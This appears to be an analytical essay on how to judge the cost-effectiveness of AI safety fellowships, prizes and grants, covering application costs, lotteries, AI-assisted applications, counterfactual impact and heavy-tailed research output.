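In an invented example, 20 scientists have equally good ideas, each worth ten weeks of research, and the funder can pay for two. Each scientist has a one-in-ten chance of funding, so a proposal is worth writing if it takes less than a week. If competition pushes everyone to spend a full week, together they give up 20 weeks of research to win projects worth 20 weeks, leaving no net gain for science.

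Career rewards can make the result even worse, because they lead people to work harder on proposals without improving the research. Reviewers' mistakes help a little, because applicants have less reason to polish a proposal if reviewers can't see the difference.

Gross and Bergstrom chose illustrative numbers for their model rather than fitting them to data. The Australian and British studies put the cost of applying at 13 or 14 per cent of the money awarded, which suggests that real competitions are far from the worst case. The model still explains why halving the length of a form might save no time, since how hard people work depends on what they can win and how many others want it.

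One argument for prizes is that when judges reward completed research, competitors put their effort into research instead of proposals. Gross and Bergstrom suggest this approach, among others, but warn that it can favour people who are already successful and encourage everyone to pursue whatever the judges measure.

### Drawing lots

Their other remedy is a partial lottery, in which the funder rejects the weak proposals and draws lots among the rest. In the example above, the funder could ask for an outline that takes a day, check that each one is sound, and draw two names. The 20 scientists would then give up four weeks of research in total instead of 20. But when the ideas differ in quality, the funded projects are worse on average, because the funder no longer tries to pick the best.

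The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots to break ties between proposals, but only after people have written and reviewed them. A German foundation that funds innovation in higher education tried drawing lots first. In 2024 it received 6,033 expressions of interest of up to 1,500 characters, drew 500, and invited only those applicants to write full proposals. It funded 152 projects from a budget of €50 million.

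*Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the whole process used €4.2 million worth of working time and that a conventional competition would have cost €13.1 million, so the lottery saved 68 per cent. Applicants and their collaborators reported spending almost 11 hours on their 1,500 characters, and the saving would have been larger if they had written them more quickly.

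The €13.1 million figure comes from a simulation based partly on what applicants said they would have done without a lottery. The foundation didn't run the two systems side by side, and the study didn't track how the projects turned out. Reviewers found the proposals about as good as they had expected. Applicants were almost evenly split over which system they preferred, but only a quarter thought the lottery would fund better projects.

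Drawing lots before anyone has read the proposals seems a poor fit for AI safety, where funders often look for a few exceptional projects. In the German scheme, an eligible applicant had a 9 per cent chance of being invited to write a full proposal, however good the idea was. A lottery among applicants who have passed a first review would be safer.

Selection data from MATS give some support for this. The information in applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A standard coding test predicted who got in, but not how mentors rated them afterwards. However, mentors rated only people who had been good enough to get in, which makes any selection test look less useful than it is. Mentors also have to work with fellows for months, and may reasonably refuse someone chosen by lottery.

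### Judges, mentors and investigators

Experienced researchers' time is worth far more than $50 an hour. In its models, for example, the Center for AI Safety counts an hour of a professor's time as ten hours of an average scientist's time.

Prizes need these people as judges. *Surveys of current status in biomedical science grant review* reports that 15 per cent of reviewers needed three hours or less to assess a proposal, and 10 per cent needed more than 24. Most reviewers often or always did this work in their own time. If three judges spent five hours each on 40 contest entries, they would need 600 hours, or almost four months of full-time work, to give away $15,000. The AI Alignment Prize's organisers found time the main burden. Judging takes just as long when the purse is ten times as large, so small prizes use the most judging time per dollar awarded.

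Fellowships use mentors' time. If a mentor spends two hours a week with each fellow for 12 weeks, 120 fellows take up 2,880 hours, or nearly one and a half working years. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $4,800 per fellow. This is a small part of the $100,000 total, but it understates what the time is worth, because a programme can't easily hire more good mentors at that price. However, fellows often work on their mentor's own research questions, so some of the mentoring time also advances the mentor's research.

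Individual grants take up investigators' time. At an assumed three hours per application, making 100 grants would take about 1,550 hours, or 16 hours per grant. That is a lot when perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world do this work.

AI Safety Camp claims that it doesn't compete with other programmes for mentors, which is fair because project leads choose and direct the teams. This also saves time for the organisers, who used to spend more time assessing applicants than on anything else and often couldn't tell who would suit a project. But the leads are researchers, so their time has value too, and participants may get less expert advice than they would at MATS.

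### What is a new researcher worth?

In one survey, people with experience in AI alignment, especially grantmaking, compared the value of various goods with that of one new technical researcher from a programme like MATS. The organiser kept 50 of the 61 replies. In the median answer, a new researcher was worth as much as $125,000 given to a good grantmaker. The organiser rounded this to $100,000 and warned that the estimates varied widely. The answers also imply that a technical AI academic is worth about five new researchers, which is another reason to value mentors' time highly.

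When the results came out, MATS could add a fellow for a quarter or a fifth of $100,000. An additional place still looks worth the money, though that cost has since risen to $40,800. But respondents were valuing a typical graduate, and the next person a programme admits is usually weaker. Many fellows have also spent dozens or hundreds of hours preparing before they apply, and 200 hours at $50 an hour would add $10,000 to the cost.

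Someone involved in running MATS replied that applicants don't form a single ranking from best to worst. Mentors look for different things and rarely compete for the same person, and adding a place often lets MATS take on another mentor. This weakens the first objection but doesn't answer the second.

### Applications written and screened by AI

AI systems have made applications much quicker to write. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* describes agents that produce a complete application from a scientist's past work, the funder's criteria and earlier winning proposals.

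Applications to 12 research funders rose by an average of 57 per cent between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). In 2025, 5 per cent fell below the quality threshold, down from 20 per cent in 2018. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who wrote up the analysis, can't yet say how much of this is due to AI.

In the full-cost formula, AI reduces applicants' hours but increases evaluators' hours. If a MATS application took two hours instead of ten and 57 per cent more people applied, applicants' total time would fall from 11 working years to about three and a half. But evaluators, whose time is scarcer, would have 57 per cent more applications to read.

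AI may also make applications less informative. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, a competition identifies good ideas only because strong proposals about them are easier to write. An AI system that writes equally well about any idea would remove that difference.

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, looked for signs of AI writing in proposals to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). When the same scientist used more AI, the proposal tended to be closer to work the agency had recently funded. At the NIH, heavier use went with a success rate about four percentage points higher and about 5 per cent more papers, but no clear increase in highly cited ones. At the NSF, there was no detectable link between AI use and either the success rate or the number of papers. The study can't show that AI caused any of this, since scientists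 may use it more for some kinds of project than others. Still, the similarity to recently funded work should worry a funder looking for unusual ideas.

Since 2025, the NIH has refused to consider applications "substantially developed by AI", a ban that Rees and Wilsdon call impossible to enforce. UKRI, which oversees Britain's research councils, will change how it assesses applications starting in October 2026, but promises to leave the final judgement to human experts.

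AI safety programmes already use AI to screen applicants. For summer 2026, MATS had a language model grade a screening test and score applicants' skills. If a person would have needed half an hour to review each of the 1,600 applications that didn't reach the last stage, this saved about 800 hours.

The scores agreed fairly well with the mentors' choices. In pairs of one applicant whom a stream had ranked and one whom no stream had ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. But the scores also determined which applicants the streams saw, so some of that agreement was automatic. Among applicants who reached the last stage, the figure was 68 per cent. It was too early to tell whether the high scorers also did better research.

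MATS also used software to estimate how much of an application AI wrote. Reviewers seem to have marked applicants down for high estimates, and the analysis recommends a clear policy so that applicants know the rules.

Rees and Wilsdon want funders to rely less on written proposals and more on people's past work. That would suit established scientists, but many fellowship applicants have little past work to show. A programme could instead pay its finalists to do a short supervised research task. Paying 240 finalists $500 each for ten hours would cost $120,000, about 1 per cent of the cost of 120 fellows. Someone would also have to spend time marking the results.

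## How much of the work would have happened anyway?

MATS admits about 5 per cent of its applicants and tries to pick those most likely to become good researchers. Many of these people would have become researchers even if MATS had turned them down. MATS reports that about 80 per cent of its earlier alumni work in AI safety or security, but this figure includes both people who do so because of the fellowship and people who would have done so anyway.

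Suppose 80 of every 100 fellows end up in the field, but 60 would have got there anyway. The fellowship then added 20 people. At roughly $100,000 each, 100 fellows cost $10 million:

$10 million ÷ 80 = $125,000 per fellow who ends up in the field

$10 million ÷ 20 = $500,000 per additional researcher

Counting only the additional researchers makes each one four times as expensive. More generally, if a place costs c, a share p of participants end up in the field, and a share q would have done so anyway, the cost per additional researcher is c ÷ (p − q). When q is close to p, a small mistake about q changes the result enormously:

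| Share who would have entered anyway | Additional researchers per 100 fellows | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 60 | $167,000 |
| 40 per cent | 40 | $250,000 |
| 60 per cent | 20 | $500,000 |
| 70 per cent | 10 | $1 million |
| 75 per cent | 5 | $2 million |

There is very little public evidence about q. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited the published results of 17 programmes, including MATS, AI Safety Camp and Anthropic's fellowship. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any similar group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Thomas-Walters is a professional evaluator with no stake in any of the programmes. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated the MATS fellowship's impact in detail several times but had never shared the results publicly. Coefficient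 Giving, the largest funder, may therefore know more than outsiders do.

Kidd also argued that the main goal of MATS is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. This is a fair objection to the table, which doesn't count the benefit of starting sooner. At the Center for AI Safety's discount rate of 20 per cent, an endless research career is worth five years of research today if it starts now and four if it starts next year, so starting a year earlier gains one year. In the example, the 20 additional researchers are worth 100 years of research. If the fellowship also helped the other 60 start a year sooner, that would add 60 years. If it added only five researchers and helped the other 75 start a year sooner, three-quarters of its benefit would come from the earlier starts.

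### Four ways to estimate the counterfactual

The table below runs from the weakest method to the strongest.

| Method | What it compares | Main weakness | Use in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking participants | What happened and what they think would have happened | They can only guess | Common |
| Tracing careers | The same people before and after | People also progress without help | Arb Research's study of AI Safety Camp |
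| Near-miss comparison | Applicants just above and just below the cut-off | It covers only borderline applicants | None published by the 17 programmes |
| Random assignment | Similar applicants who win or lose a draw | The programme has to turn away people it might have chosen | None published by the 17 programmes |

A carefully worded survey can still be more useful than a badly designed comparison, and the two methods can complement each other. For example, a near-miss comparison might show that fellows are more likely to find jobs, while a survey could suggest whether their new skills or their mentors' references were the reason.

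### What participants say

In an older survey of MATS alumni, which Kidd quotes in the discussion of *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, 78 per cent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship. But only 46 per cent of alumni answered. If 100 alumni had publications and 46 of them replied, about 36 would have given one of those two answers. Anywhere from none to all of the other 54 might have done the same, so the share for the whole group could be anything from 36 to 90 per cent.

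"Possibly" is also a weak word. Suppose half of the 78 per cent meant a one-in-four chance that the paper would not have happened without MATS, and the other half meant three in four. On average, 39 per cent of the papers would then depend on MATS, half the reported figure. MATS could have avoided this by reporting the two answers separately, or by asking people for a probability.

Ten per cent of alumni said that MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent said by one to six months. At a 20 per cent discount rate, publishing a paper six months earlier raises its value by only about a tenth.

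More specific answers are easier to use. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, which studies how the inner structure of neural networks develops during training, thinks a similar research agenda would probably have come about anyway, but more than a year later. A funder can put a rough value on a year's head start. Marius Hobbhahn's claim that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS is harder to use, because someone else might have founded a similar organisation.

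At the start of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked fellows what they would most likely be doing that winter if MATS did not exist. Of those who answered, 24 per cent said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13 per cent said alignment research with a mentor. MATS's review is inconsistent about whether people could choose more than one answer, so between 24 and 37 per cent expected to do alignment research anyway. Working at a technology company on something other than alignment was chosen by 21 per cent, and taking classes by 13 per cent.

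Asking fellows at the start has an advantage, because they don't yet feel grateful for a good experience. But the question covers only one winter. Someone who would have spent it at a technology company might have moved into AI safety that spring, while someone doing independent research might have run out of money and left the field. One fellow expected to find a job as a research engineer at an AI company but admitted this might not be realistic.

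About 30 per cent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks people this motivated are the most likely to have found their own way into alignment research. That is plausible, but unpaid fellows would still have received a mentor, an office and free housing, and may have needed those to enter the field. Their answers are therefore better evidence about the effect of the stipend than about the effect of the fellowship. After an earlier survey in which 35 per cent said the same, MATS cut the stipend from $40 an hour to $30, which freed enough money for about 18 more fellows.

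### Careers before and after

Tracing people's careers avoids relying on their guesses and can include those who ignore surveys. Arb Research did this for AI Safety Camp and judged that eight of 101 participants had plausibly changed direction. But someone who starts publishing right after a camp might have done so anyway.

A survey of the camp's past participants suggests that many would have done similar work anyway. For every person who called the camp pivotal, two said it had nudged them towards work they were already heading for. A list of publications might not show the difference between the two groups.

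Young researchers also tend to publish more as they gain experience, with or without help. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compares winners of Russian medical grants with rejected applicants. After the competition, the winners' publications and citations rose no more than those of the rejected applicants. Combining the Russian results with studies from four other countries produced a small effect, but the paper attributes it to the "maturation" of young scientists who already published often. A before-and-after study of the winners alone would have made this normal progress look like an effect of the grants.

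### Applicants who narrowly missed

If a funder ranks 200 applicants and accepts the top 100, number 100 is probably very similar to number 101. Comparing the later results of people just above and just below the cut-off therefore gives a good idea of how the funding affected borderline applicants. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, because they look for a sudden jump in results at the cut-off.

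Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied applications for standard NIH research grants between 1980 and 2000. They found that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent. This implies that the researchers would have published about 14 papers without the grant and about 15 with it. Dividing $1.7 million by all 15 gives about $113,000 a paper, but the one additional paper cost the full $1.7 million.

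Jacob and Lefgren think that scientists who didn't get an NIH grant found money elsewhere, which would explain the result even if the research was valuable. Their estimate covers what one funder added when others were available, so it can't show what would happen if all the funders left. A fellowship might also make a larger difference to someone leaving a degree to try AI safety research, who has far fewer options than an established scientist with a laboratory.

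*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied Dutch awards of €250,000 for recent PhD graduates. The Matthew effect is the tendency for early success to bring more success. The Dutch research council funded everyone above a fixed line in the rankings and nobody below it, which allowed an unusually clean comparison between applicants just above the line and those just below it.

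| Later result | Narrowly won | Narrowly missed |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Held a full professorship 10 to 16 years later | 28 per cent | 19 per cent |

The award greatly helped people's careers. Over the next eight years, narrow winners received about €180,000 more in further funding than narrow losers, not counting the original award. But publications and citations did not jump at the cut-off, so the award had no visible effect on their research.

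The difference arose partly because people who missed the first award often didn't apply for the next one. Among those who did apply, about 44 per cent of the narrow winners succeeded, compared with 25 per cent of the narrow losers. Bol and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have treated the earlier award as a sign of quality, although the winners may also have had more time to write a good proposal.

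*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports a similar pattern in Britain. Winners later brought in more research income, but their other academic results were no better overall. Women who won gained more citations than women who didn't, so an average can hide a benefit to one group.

The Dutch effect may be unusually large. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* describes a study led by Vincent Traag of 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America. Among applicants close to the cut-off, later funding went to 20 per cent of those who had won early funding and 18 per cent of those who hadn't. A gap that small could be due to chance, though a broader analysis of all applicants also found an effect. The researchers think the effect arises mostly because past winners apply more often.

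These studies suggest that AI safety fellowships should not be judged by jobs and later grants alone. If employers prefer a former fellow to an equally good person who narrowly missed a place, the fellowship would look successful in a near-miss study even if both people would have done the same research. Such a study should therefore also assess the quality of people's work, preferably by having experts read it without knowing who was a fellow.

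A comparison with rejected applicants also has to include those who left the field. *Early-career setback and future career impact* finds that scientists who narrowly missed NIH funding received an average of $0.29 million less from the agency over the next five years, but that the gap disappeared in the five years after that. The scientists who narrowly missed also outperformed the narrow winners. Traag's team found a similar result and attributes it to selection, because rejected scientists are more likely to apply again if their research is going well. A study that included only the rejected MATS applicants who were still publishing could underestimate the fellowship's effect.

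Thomas-Walters suggests checking whether applicants on each side of the cut-off are working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Programmes already have the scores, and much of the career information is public. They would need past applicants' consent or another documented legal basis to use their data. They should also publish the plan before anyone looks at the results, since a programme could otherwise release only a favourable study. ML4Good has since published an impact assessment and aims to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

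MATS would be harder to study than the Dutch awards because it has no single cut-off for admission. Only the 600 or so highest-scoring applicants for summer 2026 could apply to particular mentors, but this didn't guarantee them a place. Suppose one in ten applicants just above the line became fellows, and the fellowship raised each fellow's chance of working in the field by 20 percentage points. The share working in the field would then be only two points higher among applicants just above the line than among those just below it, and detecting that difference would take thousands of people.

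A better option would be to compare people whom a mentor ranked just high enough to accept with those the same mentor ranked just too low, then combine the results from many mentors and cohorts. This only works if mentors stick to their rankings. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* argues that the method doesn't fit many funding systems, because staff can use their own judgement as well as the reviewers' scores.

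Near-miss studies also don't directly measure the effect on the strongest applicants. If one exceptional fellow produces as much as the rest of the cohort combined, the benefit to the weakest successful applicant could be a poor guide to the programme's total value. Thomas-Walters replies that exceptional applicants are the most likely to succeed without help. Borderline applicants are the right people to study when a donor is deciding whether to pay for ten more places.

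### Drawing lots for places

Random assignment would give a clearer answer. Suppose MATS filled 40 of its 120 places as usual and the other 80 by lottery from 160 similar finalists. If 80 per cent of those admitted by lottery and 60 per cent of those turned away ended up in the field, a study of this size would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points would take about 290 people in each group, or four such cohorts.

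Kidd thinks a randomised trial would be useful but not especially high-impact. Mentors volunteer their time and decide whom to accept, so MATS can't force a fellow on them. Accepting a slightly weaker fellow could waste a top researcher's time. The most important results also take six to 18 months to appear after a fellowship, which he considers a long wait if very powerful AI may be only a few years away.

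The objection about mentors is a good one, but MATS could avoid it by drawing lots only among applicants whom a mentor considers equally good. In its review of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS described the applicants it narrowly rejected as generally quite talented, so choosing some of them at random might lower the quality of the cohort very little. The delay is a weaker objection, because starting a useful trial later would only delay its results further. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, and funders will be deciding whether to pay for more of them long before 18 months have passed.

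Some people consider a lottery unfair to the best applicants. Explaining the rules before anyone applies would help, and a programme could tell those who lose the draw that they had met its standard. They could then mention this to employers, but that would weaken the comparison between them and the fellows, since both groups would have received part of the fellowship's benefit.

### Should a prize pay for work already under way?

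The same problem led to an argument over the second round of the AI Alignment Prize, in which first prize went to a 67-page paper that was already under way. One reader saw no point in rewarding it if the goal was to encourage work that would not otherwise exist.

The prize's funder replied that he wanted a world in which people who do good alignment work have plenty of money. Paying only for work that wouldn't have happened otherwise would have left more money with him and less with researchers, which he didn't think would help. He also worried that every winner would then have to make it look as if the prize had caused their work, making it even harder for judges to tell whether it had.

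An organiser asked how anyone would even phrase such a rule. Judges would have had to decide, for example, whether Scott Garrabrant's part-finished draft from the first round qualified. A ban on work begun before the announcement would also have excluded almost any long paper and favoured what people could write in the roughly three months the round lasted.

Another reader thought the prize was meant to bring prestige to useful work, which required people to trust the judges to reward usefulness. Someone else wanted ideally to reward both usefulness and additional work, but doubted that organisers could do so without odd side effects. A critic of the award accepted that the boundary was fuzzy but thought this paper was clearly on the wrong side of it.

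It seems better to reward the best entries whether or not people would have written them anyway, because a prize can produce additional work even if none of it wins. Suppose people would have written 30 of the first round's 40 entries anyway. The $15,000 in awards would then have produced ten additional entries at $1,500 each, whichever entries won.

A prize for existing work can also encourage people to start new projects if they expect more prizes later. This argument is much stronger for a regular prize than for a single contest, and the AI Alignment Prize lasted only four rounds. Organisers could estimate the effect by asking all entrants how much of their work they did because of the contest. They should ask after paying the winners, when exaggerating can no longer help anyone win.

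### When one funder replaces another

Even if a fellowship has a large effect, a particular donation to it may not. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures supply nearly all of the donations to MATS, so they might well make up the difference if a smaller donor didn't give. A $100,000 donation may therefore save them $100,000 without increasing MATS's budget.

The donation still has some effect, because they can spend the money on something else. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that Coefficient would have paid for the place, and its next-best project is half as good. The donor's $100,000 then does as much good as $65,000 spent on a place that nobody else would have funded:

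(0.3 × $100,000) + (0.7 × $50,000) = $65,000

If Coefficient instead kept the money for a year and then funded an equally good project, the figure would be $86,000 at a discount rate of 20 per cent. A donor should therefore ask both whether the other funder would have stepped in and what it would do with its savings. A small grant to someone whom no large funder has considered is less likely to displace another funder's money.

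### Who would have filled the job?

The field may also be no larger if a fellow takes a job that someone equally good would otherwise have filled. In the earlier example, the fellowship produced 20 additional researchers for $10 million. If half of them displaced equally good people who then left the field, the field would have gained only 10 researchers, at $1 million each.

Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programmes had published anything on how much of the work would have happened anyway. The closest evidence she found was 80,000 Hours' report of 15 headhunting placements in which an employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering. A programme could ask employers whom they would have hired if its former fellow had not applied. Even if an employer had an equally good alternative, the fellowship may have saved it some of the work of finding and assessing candidates.

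Displacement matters less when jobs would otherwise stay empty. But Weronika Żurek, whose review of the field's shortages Thomas-Walters cites, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026. She thinks the field is shorter of senior mentors, experienced managers, fieldbuilders and grantmakers than of junior researchers. If she is right, producing one more junior researcher may mostly change who gets a job, while producing a good mentor could make room for several more people.

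### What recruits leave behind

The work a recruit gives up may also have been useful. Suppose a year of mentored safety research is worth 100 units. Someone who leaves an advertising company might add nearly all 100, while someone who would have done independent alignment research worth 60 adds only 40. The 24 per cent of MATS fellows who expected to work independently that winter might still have gained a lot from a mentor, but MATS shouldn't count all of their research as additional. Retraining a biosecurity researcher could help AI safety but weaken another important field.

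Mentors also give up useful work. In the same winter programme, 95 per cent of mentors said that time spent on an additional fellow would otherwise go to their own projects.

Programmes can also replace each other. One MATS fellow would otherwise have joined the Astra Fellowship, a similar programme in Berkeley, and would have gone back to PhD research only if neither had existed. Closing just one of them might have made little difference to this person. Adding up separate estimates for each programme can therefore understate what they achieve together. A small donor to MATS can reasonably assume that Astra will still exist, but a funder large enough to cut both also needs to know what would happen without either.

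## What changes if a few researchers produce most of the value?

The hypothetical fellowship that added 20 researchers for $10 million spent an average of $500,000 on each. Using that average to judge the fellowship assumes that all 20 are equally valuable. If one of them does as much good as the other 19 together, the average is misleading for all of them. Grantmakers generally believe that a few researchers do produce most of the value in AI safety, but most of the evidence comes from other sciences and doesn't separate differences in ability from differences in luck and fame.

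### How unequal is research output?

In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted how much individual chemists and physicists had published. He found that the number of people with n publications was about 1/n² of the number with one (Coile, 1977, *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*). For every 100 authors with one publication, there would be 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. About 60 per cent of authors had published only once.

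Under this rule, if nobody publishes more than 100 papers, the 6 per cent of authors who publish at least ten produce about 45 per cent of all papers.

Lotka counted papers regardless of quality. Citations are a slightly better guide to quality, and they are also very unequal. Nielsen and Andersen's *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (2021) found that, among 4 million authors, the most-cited 1 per cent increased their share of citations from 14 per cent in 2000 to 21 per cent in 2015. In many regular jobs, the top 1 per cent of workers produce only 3 or 4 per cent of the output, according to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021). By contrast, about 1 per cent of the founders in a sample from the start-up programme Y Combinator held 80 per cent of the equity.

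AI research has a similar pattern. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) covers five subfields, in which the median researcher has an h-index of around 10 and only a few reach 50.

There is much less data on AI safety. MATS reports about 150 papers, 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37. This h-index means that the 113 papers outside the top 37 have at most 37 citations each, or at most about 4,200 in total. The top 37 papers, about a quarter of the total, therefore have at least 43 per cent of the citations, and probably far more.

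Money is also concentrated. Three people received 63 per cent of the AI Alignment Prize's awards. When Arb Research assessed AI Safety Camp, the camp's follow-on projects had raised about $600,000. The median funded project got $20,000 at first, while some got more than $100,000. But judges and funders may respond to reputation as well as quality, so these figures don't show how much the work reduced the risks from AI.

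### The arithmetic of a heavy tail

The usual model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that someone produces more than x is proportional to 1/xᵃ. A lower exponent a means a heavier tail. At a = 1.5, doubling the bar leaves about a third as many people above it. The share of the total that the top fraction p produces is:

share = p^(1 − 1/a)

At a = 1.5, the top 1 per cent therefore produce 0.01^(1/3), or about 22 per cent, of the value. The last column of the table shows how far the typical person falls below the average.

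| Exponent a | Share of the top 1 per cent | Share of the top 10 per cent | Median person's output, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 per cent | 22 per cent | 84 per cent |
| 2 | 10 per cent | 32 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 1.5 | 22 per cent | 46 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 1.2 | 46 per cent | 68 per cent | 30 per cent |

Nielsen and Andersen found 21 per cent, which is close to the row for 1.5. Regular jobs look more like the first row.

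Real data rarely fit a Pareto distribution exactly. *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?* (Spain, Credé and colleagues, 2017) argues that earlier researchers were wrong to conclude that job performance follows this distribution. 80,000 Hours thinks that the log-normal distribution, which has a somewhat thinner tail, usually fits better, but that the data often can't show which of the two is right.

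A log-normal distribution arises when output depends on several factors multiplied together, so a small advantage in each becomes a large advantage overall. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. Someone who gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes 35 per cent of such projects, while someone who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes 90 per cent.

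### Why one cohort's average is a poor guide

At a = 1.5, people in the top 1 per cent produce about 22 times the average. A cohort of 30 drawn at random has a 26 per cent chance of including at least one. Output per person is typically about 0.8 times the average in a cohort with none, and about 1.5 times the average in a cohort with one. A programme that changed nothing could therefore seem to have nearly doubled its results from one year to the next.

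More data help less than usual. The error in an average normally shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so ten times as many people cut it by about two-thirds. For a Pareto distribution with an exponent between 1 and 2, the error shrinks in proportion to:

1 ÷ n^(1 − 1/a)

At a = 1.5, the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of participants, so ten times as many participants only about halve it. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many participants, or a million times as many at a = 1.2. No AI safety programme will have that many alumni. If output is log-normal, the error eventually shrinks faster, but the average of a cohort of 30 can still be far from the true mean.

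A single outlier has little effect on a percentage of participants. When Arb Research estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of camp participants became researchers because of the camp, no single person could change the figure by more than one percentage point. But the estimate counts an exceptional researcher the same as someone who published once and stopped. Arb accepted that judging the researchers' quality could change its conclusion about whether to fund the camp.

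### Ability, luck and attention

A few people win most of the money in a lottery, but they win by luck, so there is no talent to look for. Before paying to find the best researchers, a funder needs to know how much of the difference between researchers will last.

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years, counting each paper's citations ten years after publication. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel prize for his first paper, while John Fenn won one for work he published late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire.

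They then proposed a model in which a paper's impact depends on the scientist and the project:

citations = Q × p

Q is the scientist's ability to get the most out of a project, and stays roughly constant over a career. The project's potential, p, is luck in the model, because all scientists draw their projects at random from the same pool. A scientist with a higher Q than about five in six scientists gets 1.6 times as many citations as the median scientist would from the same project, while a project with a higher p than about five in six projects gets 2.6 times as many as the median project would with the same scientist.

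On a logarithmic scale, ability (Q) has a variance of 0.21 and luck (p) has a variance of 0.93, so ability explains 0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.93), or 18 per cent, of the differences between individual papers. Luck averages out over many papers, so ability would explain 53 per cent of the differences in people's average result over five papers and 82 per cent over 20. Most fellowship applicants have far fewer than 20 papers.

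The same estimates show how heavy the tail would be if each factor worked alone:

| Source of the differences | Share of the top 1 per cent | Share of the top 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Ability (Q) | 3 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Ability and number of papers | 7 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Ability and luck, for single papers | 10 per cent | 42 per cent |

On these figures, ability per paper is no more unequal than output in a regular job. The tail gets much heavier when differences in the number of papers, or luck, are included. Even counting both ability and number of papers, only about one physicist in 1,200 would reach ten times the average. These results are a reason to doubt the assumption, made in the salary estimates in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, that a funder could reliably hire scientists that good.

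However, Sinatra and colleagues studied people who had already spent 20 years in physics. Beginners probably differ more from one another, since many of the weakest leave before then. It also isn't clear what Q measures. It could partly reflect a scientist's education, employer or choice of subfield.

The pattern that Sinatra and colleagues attribute to ability might even reflect how people cite. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) describes a simple model in which a scientist picks a few papers at random, cites them and copies some of their references. Papers that already have citations then collect more, whether or not they are better. The paper argues that an improved version of this model could produce the same pattern.

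Researchers also get unequal attention. Leading authors cite each other four to five times as often as expected by chance, according to Information Matters' *The Growing Divide in Scientific Attention* (2025). Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021) points out that citation inequality may have grown partly because teams are larger and their senior members get credit for everyone's papers. An AI safety researcher who supervises 20 fellows could therefore look 20 times as productive as one who works alone.

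A funder can, however, influence the choice of topic. Physicists in the model draw their projects at random, but a mentor can steer a fellow away from a question that doesn't matter. The Center for AI Safety rates some topics as ten times as valuable as others. If the differences are really that large, helping ordinary researchers choose better questions may do more good than searching for slightly better researchers.

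### Can a fellowship spot the best people early?

Some evidence suggests that early results predict later ones. 80,000 Hours considers science the clearest case of a field where a few people achieve far more than the rest and where it is partly predictable who they will be. For example, scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, predict contestants' later publications.

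Data from MATS offer a test closer to AI safety. The 2026 write-up of its selection process compares what fellows put in their applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In the three cohorts before summer 2026, the applications explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. (Its text says less than 25 per cent in every cohort, but two of the three figures in its own table are higher.)

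Each cohort contributed only 55 to 67 fellows, and the estimates have not been tested on new people. In a group of 57, five useless pieces of information would explain about 9 per cent of the variation by chance. The 8 per cent is therefore consistent with the applications being no help in predicting how that cohort would do.

A standard coding test did no better. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that, 70 to 78 per cent of the time, a randomly chosen person who cleared the mentors' bar had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. But among fellows, the correlation between test scores and mentors' ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in the three cohorts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

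The write-up recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because mentors rated only admitted fellows, and those with low coding scores may have been admitted for other strengths. The results are a good reason not to rank finalists by the test, but they don't show that it is useless for screening 2,200 applicants.

Mentors also rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, rather than on the impact of their research. Mentors who like a fellow tend to give high scores on all four, and this overall impression accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in the scores.

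A ten-point scale can't show a heavy tail either. Each cohort's average score was between 7.2 and 7.5, so even a fellow who will produce 20 times as much as the others can score only about 1.4 times the average.

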